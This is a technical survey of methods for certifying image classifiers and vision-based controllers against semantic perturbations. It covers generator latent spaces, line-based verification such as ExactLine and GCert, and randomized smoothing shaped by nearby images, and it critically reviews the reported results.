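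If small changes can't fool people, the theorem implies that a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can't accurately model natural images. Other proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption on photographs reduced to several resolutions. They found instead that the share of the space occupied by each class shrank exponentially as the resolution increased. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way.

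Concentration alone isn't enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that classifiers became easier to fool as image resolution increased, but they did not determine whether the cause was the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Their finding doesn't refute the theorem about generators, because that theorem allows images to lie on a very thin surface.

### Separate generators for each class

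The limit on latent robustness applies when images of different classes share one latent space. If each class has its own decoder, as in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, every code for the "5" decoder should produce a 5. A perfect classifier then assigns the same label throughout that latent space, so the set A is empty and enlarging it adds nothing.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, worked out what remains of the limit in this case. They apply the isoperimetric inequality to the codes that the classifier gets wrong. If these are a share α of a class's codes, the share within η of an error is at least

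Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + η)

If the error rate is 1%, at least 9% of codes are within distance 1 of an error, and at least 37% are within distance 2. For any fixed distance, this minimum share approaches zero as the error rate does.

Conditioning on the original photograph can also allow large latent radii. Wong and Kolter's codes describe only alterations such as fog and blur, which shouldn't change the class, so their certificates at a latent radius of 3.9 don't conflict with the limit.

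Zhang and colleagues also compared their limit with the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers on generated images. For ten ImageNet classes and an L2 budget of 3, the limit was 80.0%, but the best classifier reached 27.8% under a pixel attack. For digits, the figures were 97.2% and 58.9%. Accuracy was much closer to the limit when the attack was restricted to images the generator could produce, although that attack is harder and may have missed errors. The limit therefore explains little of these classifiers' weakness against pixel attacks.

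They estimate a Lipschitz constant of 27.01 for a digit GAN with a single latent space, and report that the limit of Fawzi and colleagues is then vacuous for L2 budgets below 3. The simplified formulas in the 2018 paper are vacuous in that range, but the full sum is positive for every η above zero. With ten equally common digits, the full sum implies that a perturbation of size 3 or less can change the classifier's answer on at least 18% of the images.

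### Rounding to the nearest generated image

The classifier on the circle had high in-distribution robustness but almost no unconstrained robustness. Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify any such classifier f to increase its unconstrained robustness. For an input x′, the modified classifier finds the code z* whose image G(z*) is closest to x′ and returns f(G(z*)). It agrees with f on every generated image, so it has the same accuracy and in-distribution robustness there. Its unconstrained robustness is at least r_in/2.

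To prove this, take a generated image x and any input x′ to which the new classifier gives a different answer:

1. G(z*) is the generated image closest to x′, so it is at least as close to x′ as x is.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to G(z*) is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to G(z*). It is therefore at most twice the distance from x to x′.
3. G(z*) is a generated image with a different answer from x, so its distance from x is at least r_in.
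4. The distance from x to x′ is therefore at least r_in/2.

At the top of the circle, this guarantees a robustness of 1.41/2 ≈ 0.71, up from 0.01. The true robustness is 1, because the nearest point on the circle stays in the upper half until the input reaches the horizontal axis.

The first step needs the exact nearest image. If a search returns an image up to s farther from x′ than the nearest one, the same argument guarantees only a radius of (r_in − s)/2. Searching for z* with gradients gives no upper limit on s, because it may get stuck far from the best code.

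The theorem also assumes that x is a generated image. If x is a real photograph at a distance e from its nearest generated image, the guaranteed radius is r_in/2 − e, with r_in measured at the generated image. For a photograph with 224 by 224 pixels, the reconstruction error that Shaar and colleagues measured corresponds to an L2 distance of about 20. Unless a search found a closer generated image, r_in would have to exceed 40 for the guarantee to cover any change to the photograph.

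The theorem is consistent with the failure of Defense-GAN, which rounds inputs in approximately this way. Jalal and colleagues found misclassified generated images close to the original digits, so r_in, and therefore r_in/2, was small.

Fawzi and colleagues measured all three distances for networks that classify house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, using images from GANs with 100-number codes. The table gives latent robustness as a percentage of the typical length of a code, and the other two distances as percentages of the typical length of an image. For a quarter of the images, robustness was no higher than the value shown. The "Any classifier" rows give the theoretical upper limits on these values.

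| Images and classifier | Error rate | Latent | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers: | | | | |
| Any classifier | | 1.6 | 36 | 36 |
| Small LeNet | 11% | 0.61 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10: | | | | |
| Any classifier | | 1.6 | 10 | 10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
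| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

On house numbers, latent robustness was within a factor of three of the limit. The image-space limits were much looser, more than ten times the measured distances. Fawzi and colleagues attribute this to the Lipschitz step, which treats G as if it stretched every code change by the largest possible amount. The measured distances come from attacks, so the true distances may be smaller.

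For house numbers, the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness fell from about 8 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that more complex classifiers come closer to the factor of two that rounding guarantees. The CIFAR-10 results don't fit this pattern, because the ratio was about 21 for VGG and 30 for the more accurate Wide ResNet. Adversarial training on pixels reduced the Wide ResNet's ratio to about 4, because it raised unconstrained robustness tenfold but in-distribution robustness by only 40%.

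If the measured distances are right, exact rounding would raise the ordinary Wide ResNet's unconstrained robustness from 0.020% to at least 0.3% of an image's length. That is more than the 0.20% from adversarial training, and exact rounding would not reduce accuracy on generated images. But nobody knows how to do exact rounding for a large generator.

### From a pixel radius to a latent radius

One conversion between the two kinds of certificate is always safe. Suppose a certificate proves that f gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance R of x = G(z), and G has Lipschitz constant L. A code change u moves the image by at most L||u||. If ||u|| ≤ R/L, the new image is within R of x, so the certificate covers it. An image-space radius of R therefore covers a latent radius of

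R/L

For example, if R = 0.58 and L = 10, the latent radius is 0.058, about 0.6% of the typical norm of a 100-number latent code. A latent radius of 1 would require an image-space radius of 10, about three times the distance needed to erase the tail of a handwritten 8.

A Lipschitz constant of 10 is realistic for a digit generator. Zhang and colleagues estimated constants of about 8 to 10 for the separate digit classes and 10 to 15 for ten ImageNet classes. They tried 2,000 random changes around each of 1,000 codes and may have missed directions in which the generator stretches distances more, so their estimates can't replace the proven upper limit on L that a certificate needs.

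*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) computes such limits for generators of digits and CIFAR-10 images. The limits loosen as the region of latent space grows, but the conversion only needs one that holds within R/L of z.

For a real photograph that the generator reproduces with an error of e, the latent radius falls to (R − e)/L. With e = 0.3 in the same example, the radius would be 0.028, and with e above 0.58 the certificate would cover no codes.

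### Why a latent radius gives no pixel radius

A certificate for every code within distance ρ of z covers all the images those codes produce, but it can miss other images very close to G(z). Some of these may come from distant codes, like points on the next turn of a spiral. A proof that G satisfies a two-sided Lipschitz condition would rule this out, because the condition keeps the images of distant codes apart.

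No condition on G can make a latent certificate cover images that G can't produce. Starting from the top of the circle, the first classifier gives the same answer for every code change smaller than 0.25, yet a pixel change of just over 0.01 can alter it. The latent certificate would still hold if that pixel distance were a millionth. Rounding each input to the nearest generated image would give the missing images a code, but any resulting guarantee would apply to the classifier with rounding, not to f.

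Certificates based on an encoder don't have this gap. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) splits a classifier into an encoder and a second part that classifies the encoder's output. If the second part's prediction is constant within a radius R of that output, and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the whole classifier's prediction is constant within R/L of the input image. The certificate covers every pixel change up to that size, because an encoder accepts any image.

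## Certifying a classifier along lines in latent space

The usual way to certify a latent perturbation set is to join the generator G and the classifier f into one network, f∘G, which takes a code and returns a label. The image is then an intermediate layer, so a verifier built for ordinary networks can in principle handle f∘G. The verifier has to prove that f∘G returns the same label for every code in some simple set. The simplest useful set is a straight line between two codes, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev used for their images of turning heads.

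### Why convex methods fail

Most fast verifiers enclose the possible values at each layer in a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. This suits norm balls, which are convex. But a decoder maps a straight line of codes to a curved path of images, and a convex set around that path also contains many images that are not on it.

Suppose a decoder draws a white dot that moves across a row of three pixels, from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Any convex set that contains the first and last images also contains their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5). The decoder never draws this image, which has two grey dots. If the images are faces, the average is two overlaid heads. The verifier has to prove that the classifier is right about the overlay too, and the proof will probably fail even if the classifier is right about every image on the path.

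Mirman and colleagues tried two of the more precise convex methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, on 100 pairs of handwritten digits. Both were fast, but neither could prove anything.

### Following the line exactly

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, avoid convex sets by tracking the line itself. Their method, ExactLine, relies on the fact that a layer of weighted sums turns one straight segment into another. A ReLU layer bends a segment only where one of its coordinates crosses zero. If coordinate i runs from Q_i at one end to R_i at the other, the crossing is at this fraction of the way along:

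α = −Q_i / (R_i − Q_i)

ExactLine cuts the segment at every crossing and passes each piece on to the next layer as a new segment.

Their example is a network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and computes an approval score and a premium for a loan:

score = ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3)
premium = ReLU(2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3)

Suppose someone earns $30,000 at age 20 and their income rises steadily to $50,000 at age 30. Before the ReLU units, the score rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along, and the premium falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero at two thirds. These crossings divide the line into three pieces, and the outputs at the ends of the pieces are (0, 4), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The outputs change linearly between these four points, so the points determine the network's output at every age from 20 to 30.

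Certifying a classifier then requires checking only the ends of each piece. The gap between two class scores also changes linearly on a piece, so a label with the highest score at both ends has the highest score everywhere in between. In exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete on the line, and it can find errors that sampling misses. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" that Sotoudeh and Thakur's samples had missed inside a region of "weak left".

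The difficulty is the number of pieces, since each can split again at the next layer. With l ReLU layers of d units each, there may be on the order of d^l pieces, or a billion for three layers of 1,000 units. Most units never change sign along the line, so the actual number is usually far smaller. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. Decoders are harder than classifiers, though. Mirman and colleagues point out that the path of images is highly curved and better generative models produce more pieces.

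### Replacing short pieces with boxes

Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine (renamed GenProve in a later version), tracks long pieces exactly and encloses groups of short neighbouring pieces in boxes, which it propagates through the network using interval arithmetic. Each piece or box is weighted by the share of the original latent line it represents.

In their worked example, an image has only two pixels and the decoder has turned the latent line into a chain of four segments:

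(1, 2) → (−1, 3) → (−1, 3.5) → (1, 4.5) → (3.5, 2)

The weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier then processes the chain as follows:

1. Two of the segments cross zero at their midpoints, so a ReLU layer splits each into two pieces of weight 0.1. The chain now has six pieces.
2. The first five pieces are short and close together. They all fit in a box that runs from 0 to 1 in one coordinate and from 2 to 4.5 in the other. The box replaces them and takes their total weight, 0.6. The long last piece stays exact, with weight 0.4.
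3. The final layer computes a score for each of two classes. Class 1 has the higher score everywhere in the box.
4. At one point on the remaining segment the scores are 2.75 for class 1 and 3 for class 2, so class 1 doesn't win on the whole segment.

A region counts towards the lower bound only if the classifier predicts class 1 everywhere in it. The lower bound is therefore 0.6, meaning that the classifier predicts class 1 for at least 60% of the codes on the line. Tracking all six pieces exactly would take more work than using the box and give the same bound under this rule.

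The upper bound counts every region where class 1 wins at least once. The long segment starts at a corner of the box, where class 1 wins, so the upper bound here is 1. ApproxLine can tighten the bounds on exact segments by calculating the fraction of each segment where class 1 wins. The remaining gap comes only from boxes where class 1 wins at some points but not others, because the method doesn't track where in a box the images lie.

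Without any boxes, ApproxLine is the same as ExactLine. If it puts the whole line in a box at the start, it becomes ordinary interval arithmetic. Mirman and colleagues begin with few boxes and use more if the graphics card runs out of memory.

### Turning heads and added mustaches

ApproxLine was tested on CelebA, where each photograph of a face has labels for 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the share of the line between the two latent codes on which the detector's answers stayed the same. The upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and the calculation took under 30 seconds.

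On the same task, exact tracking often ran out of memory and sampling often reached the 60-second time limit. For a share near 50%, sampling would need almost four million images to get an interval that narrow with 99.99% confidence.

For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues used a single photograph and report that, in the worst case, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line. The others changed somewhere on it, but the proof can't show whether the detector made a mistake or the decoder altered the face. The results also differed between the four autoencoders they tried. They therefore describe the method as a check that the two networks are consistent with each other, so it tests the detector only if one trusts the decoder.

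They also added a mustache to one face by moving its code in a direction calculated from 80,000 training images. This time 30 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The answer "no beard" held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

The percentage is very precise, but it depends on where the path ends. If the answers changed only in the second half of the path, a path half as long would have scored 100%. Some of the changed answers may also be correct, if the decoder drew something like a beard along with the mustache.

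### One direction for each kind of change

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object to drawing a line between the codes of two images. The second image may not exist, for example if one has a photograph of a dog standing but none of it lying down. The person's apparent gender may also change along a line between two views of a face, and a line between a picture and a copy rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°.

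Their method, GCert, needs only one image and a direction. It finds directions with the generator's Jacobian J, a table of how fast each pixel changes as each latent number changes. A small latent perturbation u changes the image by about Ju, and the squared length of this change is

||Ju||² = uᵀ(JᵀJ)u

The matrix JᵀJ therefore shows which latent directions change the image most. GCert works as follows:

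1. Retrain the generator so that its images change gradually along straight lines, a condition that the guarantee depends on.
2. Find the code z of the image.
3. Compute JᵀJ, separate out a part that Yuan and colleagues treat as noise, and split the rest into perpendicular directions. Choose one, v, that makes the desired change.
4. Certify f∘G on the segment from z to z + δv, where δ is the largest change allowed.

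For a local change such as closing the eyes, GCert uses only the pixels around the eyes to find a direction, then removes any part of it that would affect the rest of the face. For weather, it uses a generator that adds rain or fog to a photograph, with a single number setting the strength of the effect. GCert found about 35 usable directions on large photographs of faces, but only two to four on CIFAR-10. It can't certify changes that never appear in the generator's training data.

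Yuan and colleagues give the computational complexity of earlier complete methods as on the order of (2^N)^L for a classifier with L layers of up to N neurons. GCert reduces this to (N²)^L, assuming that adding the generator doubles the number of layers. For N = 100, the factor per layer falls from about 10^30 to 10,000. The complexity is polynomial in N for a fixed number of layers, but still exponential in the number of layers. The reduction comes from using ExactLine and certifying a line instead of a high-dimensional region, so certifying a whole region takes no less computation than before.

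For handwritten digits, they measured how far each classifier's answer provably stayed the same, averaged over 100 images:

| Classifier | Rotation | Shift | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% |
| Same, trained on transformed digits | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% |

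Each certificate took less than four seconds. The ranking is plausible, since convolutional layers and training on transformed images should both help with rotations and shifts.

For faces, they combined GCert with GenProve and tested a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The table gives bounds on the share of altered images for which its answer stayed the same:

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound |
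|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened, closed or given glasses | 60.3% | 69.7% |

They also certified a network that steers a car, using 500 photographs from a dashboard camera and a faster, incomplete verifier. The share of photographs with a certificate fell from 97.5% in light rain to 70.9% in heavy rain, and from 96.2% in light fog to 61.7% in heavy fog. Some failures may be due to loose bounds rather than changes in the steering.

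Yuan and colleagues also compared GCert with DeepG, which bounds the pixel values of rotated images without a generator. For rotations of up to 30°, the average range of values per pixel was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. They attribute the narrower range to GCert's greater precision, but a generator that left out some rotated images would also narrow it. GCert covers only the generator's versions of the rotated images, while DeepG has to cover every image that a true rotation can produce.

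### What a line leaves out

A certificate for a line covers one change to one image, as one generator renders it. Suppose the correct label's margin is 1 − 0.8a − 0.8b, where a is the amount of rotation and b the amount of shift, each from 0 to 1. With either change alone, the margin never falls below 0.2, so both lines get a certificate. At a = b = 0.7, however, the margin is −0.12 and the classifier is wrong. This combination has an L2 length of 0.99, so certifying both lines out to a length of 1 does not certify the latent ball of radius 1.

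Certifying more lines helps find errors but can't certify the ball, because any finite number of lines leaves almost all of the ball's volume uncovered. A proof for the ball also needs a bound on how much the scores can change between the lines.

The line also starts at the photograph's reconstruction, not at the photograph itself. Running the classifier separately on the real photograph checks only that image, not its real variants. In the experiment with pairs of celebrities, Mirman and colleagues compared each of the detector's answers along the line with its answer for the reconstruction at the start, so a detector that misread the reconstruction and repeated the mistake along the whole line would have had a perfect score.

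### Whole balls of learned changes

Certifying a whole latent ball is possible if the networks are small enough and the codes describe only a few kinds of change. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) did this with Wong and Kolter's conditional VAEs, in which the codes describe alterations to a given image. They certified classifiers of handwritten digits against changes in scale, brightness, contrast and blur, and CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes in brightness and fog.

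Their main technical problem was the last layer of the generator. Many generators end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, while most verifiers expect functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues enclose the sigmoid between straight lines and refine this enclosure only where necessary:

1. Try to prove the property with the loose enclosure. If this works, the property also holds for the real network.
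2. If it fails, the verifier returns a counterexample. Check whether the real sigmoid could produce it. For instance, the enclosure may allow an input of 0 to give an output of 0.7, when the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5.
3. If the counterexample is impossible, tighten the enclosure around that point and try again. If it is possible, the classifier has failed.

A person can look at a genuine counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which presents the same method, recommends that people routinely check counterexamples and confirm that the generator's changes are realistic. It also identifies the limited capacity of current verifiers as a constraint on the method.

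### Generators as camera models

The same construction can help verify a network that steers a vehicle using camera images. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images such a system might receive. For verification, a generator can replace the camera. Its inputs are the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading, and a few latent numbers for everything else that affects the image. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with only a few inputs.

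Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to an aircraft taxiing down a runway. The controller uses tiny greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, then trained a smaller network to imitate it so that a verifier could handle it. The proof works like this:

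1. Divide the possible states (distance from the centre line and heading) into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed latent code.
3. Use the equations of motion to find all the cells that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat, and check whether the aircraft can ever leave the runway.

The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions, provided it isn't pointing too far off course. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10°, it reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers a full box of latent codes rather than just a line, which is feasible because the latent space has only two dimensions.

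The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, much as Wong and Kolter did for their necessary subset property. The worst match showed the edge of the runway at a slightly wrong angle. Even a close match doesn't guarantee that the controller would steer the same way for the real image. Katz and colleagues also had to drop the outer part of the latent range, from 0.8 to 1 in either direction, because the generator often produced flawed images there.

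In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found that this method greatly overestimates where a vehicle can go. One cause is that it combines the extreme states in a cell with the extreme steering angles, even if no single state leads to both. Another is that it rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. They reduced both errors by joining several time steps into one large network and verifying that. For the taxiing aircraft, the final reachable set shrank from 661 cells to 240.

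Rounding matters even more in their second task, where a car has to brake before it hits an obstacle. The cells are 60 centimetres long, and a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 1.5 centimetres in each 0.05-second step. Rounding still adds the whole next cell to the reachable set, so after enough steps the verifier can't rule out a collision, however slowly the car is moving. Verifying one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe. With three steps joined together, they proved 2,669 safe, while simulations found collisions from 3,463. The other 3,868 remained undecided.

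*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a compromise that covers every latent code but only a random sample of starting states, so the guarantee is statistical.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent numbers so that their camera model generates one image for each state. They argue that a GAN's latent numbers have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images that the camera would never produce. On four control tasks, their bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, and their model's images were closer to the real ones. However, the proof no longer covers variation in light or weather.

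In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept the latent numbers but gave each one a physical meaning. They also improved the verifier, mainly by working backwards from collisions as well as forwards from the start. On the braking task with Cai and colleagues' greyscale GAN, they settled all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding at least one start that leads to a collision in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics card, nearly all of it on cells that were previously undecided.

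That complete result is for a GAN that models the camera poorly. Its images scored 0.449 against simulated camera frames on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Akinwande and colleagues' own model for colour images scored 0.823 with fewer than 30,000 parameters. With this model, they settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours and had not yet analysed most of the rest.

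For the colour version, they estimated the distance to the obstacle with a smaller convolutional network instead of the original attention-based one. In a separate test with a 10-hour limit, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size, although the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. They trained and tested the camera models only on simulated frames, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the models to a real camera.

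## Certifying with random noise in latent space or along the data

Complete verifiers took hundreds of hours on the braking task, although its networks are tiny compared with a modern image classifier. Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks, but the standard version adds equally strong noise to every pixel and certifies only an L2 ball. To certify more natural changes, researchers have added noise to a generator's latent code or shaped the pixel noise to match the differences between real images. A related method uses no noise and calculates a radius in pixel space from an image's position in an encoder's latent space. These methods differ in both the function they certify and the set of inputs the certificate covers.

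### Noise on the generator's code

Let G be a generator and f a classifier. Smoothing in latent space defines a new classifier g that takes a code z:

g(z) = the most common label of f(G(z + δ)), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The smoothing theorem applies to any function that returns labels, including f∘G. If the most likely label has a probability of at least p, g returns that label for every code within σΦ⁻¹(p) of z.

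The certificate applies to g, not f, and covers a ball of latent codes. Like other latent certificates, it gives no radius in pixel space.

Wong and Kolter smoothed codes that describe alterations to a given photograph, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) smoothed codes that describe a whole image. Their paper, *Interpretable but Fragile*, tests whether concept bottleneck models are more robust than ordinary classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first estimates attributes that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from them.

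They used CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. They certified only generated images, which came from a StyleGAN for the birds and a BigGAN for RIVAL-10. For each image they drew 1,000 noisy codes and set the overall confidence at 95%. They repeated the test on five random subsets of 200 images.

Generated images have no true labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only images on which the ordinary classifier and the bottleneck model agreed, and they treated the shared answer as correct. If both models call a generated sparrow a finch, "finch" counts as the right answer. This selection probably also removes many of the harder images. The table gives the results for birds, with radii averaged over the images that each smoothed classifier got right:

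| σ | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: radius | Bottleneck: accuracy | Bottleneck: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |

The bottleneck gave no advantage except slightly higher accuracy at the lowest noise level. The average radius leaves out more failures as σ grows, which makes the radii seem to keep growing. If failures count as a radius of zero, the ordinary classifier's average is 0.084 at σ = 0.10 and 0.079 at σ = 0.30. Without smoothing, the same classifier changed its answer on 27.1% of the birds at the smallest latent budget in the study.

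On RIVAL-10, both smoothed classifiers were 100% accurate at every noise level, with an average radius of about 2.46σ that hardly varied between subsets. Even if all 1,000 noisy codes produce the same label, this procedure can't certify much more than 2.5σ. The RIVAL-10 radii therefore mostly reflect the number of samples, and more samples would have produced larger radii for the same classifiers.

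Zhang and colleagues also smoothed over the generator's concepts by randomly switching each one on or off. The certified radius is the number of concepts that can change without affecting the answer. For birds, the average was below 0.01, so hardly any image had a certificate for even one change. For RIVAL-10, the average reached about 3 of the 18 concepts when each had a 20% chance of switching.

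They caution that results may differ for real images outside the generator's manifold, and that their tests don't replace tests with pixel attacks.

### Noise shaped by nearby images

A generator isn't necessary if the dataset itself can show how images vary. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, add noise directly to the photograph, but only in directions in which similar photographs differ. The method works as follows:

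1. Find the 500 images in the dataset that are closest to x in L2 distance.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these neighbours. This gives perpendicular directions in which they vary, with the variance λ_j along each direction j. For 500 images there are at most 499 such directions, although each image has 150,528 pixel values.
3. Draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ√λ_j along direction j, and none outside these directions.
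4. Run f on 30 noisy copies of x to guess the winning label. Run it on 100 more to get a lower limit p on that label's probability.
5. Divide each coordinate by √λ_j, a step called whitening. The noise now has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so the usual theorem gives a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p).
6. Undo the division. The ball of radius r becomes an ellipsoid around x that extends r√λ_j along direction j.

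Suppose the neighbours have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. With r = 0.6, the ellipsoid extends 6 units in the first direction and 0.6 in the second. It has no thickness in directions where the neighbours don't vary, so it leaves out almost all pixel noise.

The table compares this method with equal noise in all directions at the same σ. It gives the percentage of answers that were correct and had a certificate:

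| Task | σ = 0.1: equal | σ = 0.1: shaped | σ = 0.5: equal | σ = 0.5: shaped | σ = 1: equal | σ = 1: shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile or no smile, CelebA | 72 | 92 | 45 | 92 | 45 | 86 |
| Smile or no smile, CelebA-HQ | 83 | 92 | 50 | 93 | 50 | 86 |
| Labelling each pixel of a face | 90.5 | 94.0 | 26.9 | 84.3 | 27.0 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet classes from concepts | 45.8 | 68.6 | 0 | 63.8 | 0 | 47.2 |

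In the last row, the noise changes a list of concept strengths that a network computes from the photograph, such as how strongly the photograph suggests a particular object. The classifier that uses this list is 78.6% accurate without noise.

Niazi and colleagues also smoothed CLIP's image embeddings in a test where the model must pick the right caption for a photograph. Some of the wrong captions replace an ordinary noun with a dangerous object. At σ = 0.1, the right caption came first for 41.5% of photographs with shaped noise and 3.1% with equal noise. These figures are accuracies under noise, with no certified radius.

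### Is the comparison fair?

On CelebA at σ = 0.5, the result is 92% with shaped noise and 45% with equal noise. The equal noise was so strong that the classifier labeled almost every photograph "no smile", which is correct for the 45% of test faces that aren't smiling. The same failure gives 50% on CelebA-HQ. The 45% therefore isn't evidence of partial robustness, and comparing it with 92% doesn't show that shaped noise is about twice as good.

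The equal-noise classifier was also at a disadvantage because Niazi and colleagues, unlike Cohen and colleagues, didn't train their classifiers on noisy images. Training on noise might also help with shaped noise, but shaped noise already resembles the differences between ordinary faces.

The same σ also produces very different amounts of noise. At σ = 0.5, equal noise has a typical L2 length of 194 and shaped noise only about 30. Niazi and colleagues therefore ran two further versions with the same typical length as the shaped noise. One spreads it equally over all pixel directions, and the other spreads it equally over the neighbours' PCA directions. The table gives certified accuracy on CelebA in percent:

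| σ | Equal noise, original length | Equal noise, matched length | Equal noise within PCA directions | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

Shaped noise scored 91% at σ = 0.5 in this comparison, against 92% in the main results. Matching the length raised the score for equal noise from 45% to 80%, so the amount of noise explains about three quarters of the original gap. Restricting the noise to the PCA directions explains most of the rest. Scaling it by the neighbours' variance added only two to four points at these higher noise levels, or two to four faces in the test set of 100 photographs.

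At σ = 1, the choice of directions matters much more, with 82% inside the PCA directions and 47% outside them. The classifier tolerates changes that resemble differences between faces better than it tolerates static of the same length. This doesn't make one certificate stronger than the other, because they cover different sets.

With matched noise at σ = 0.5, the standard deviation per pixel value is about 0.078, and with 100 samples the largest possible certified ball has an L2 radius of about 0.12. The largest possible ellipsoid extends about 2 units along a typical PCA direction, about 17 times as far. It therefore reaches outside the ball, but it doesn't contain the ball because it covers at most 499 directions, while the ball covers all 150,528.

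### How much natural variation the ellipsoid covers

Certified accuracy counts any correct answer with a positive radius, however small. With 100 samples and a 0.1% allowance for error, p can't exceed 0.933 even if every noisy copy gets the same label. This limits the radius r to about 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for the 100,000 samples Cohen and colleagues used. Niazi and colleagues found that more samples gave larger radii, but the accuracy gap between the two methods remained.

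At σ = 0.5, r is at most 0.75, measured in standard deviations of the neighbours. A change of that size in a single direction might well be visible, but real photographs differ in many directions at once.

A calculation shows how large those differences are. After whitening, any two of the 500 neighbours are exactly the same distance apart:

√(2 × 499) ≈ 31.6

This follows from using all 499 directions spanned by 500 affinely independent images. A ball of radius 0.75 is 1.5 across, so the ellipsoid can contain at most one of the neighbours used to shape it, and probably contains none. It covers slight changes in the directions that separate real faces, but not changes as large as the difference between two faces.

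The noise may also change the correct label. According to Niazi and colleagues, it alters smiles, opens or closes mouths, and changes hair and skin tone. Their classifier has to detect smiles. If the noise turns a smile into a neutral expression, "smile" is no longer the right answer, yet a vote for it still increases the certified radius. The small ellipsoids probably contain few changed smiles, but the noise reaches much further. At σ = 0.5, its typical length after whitening is about 11, some 15 times the largest possible radius.

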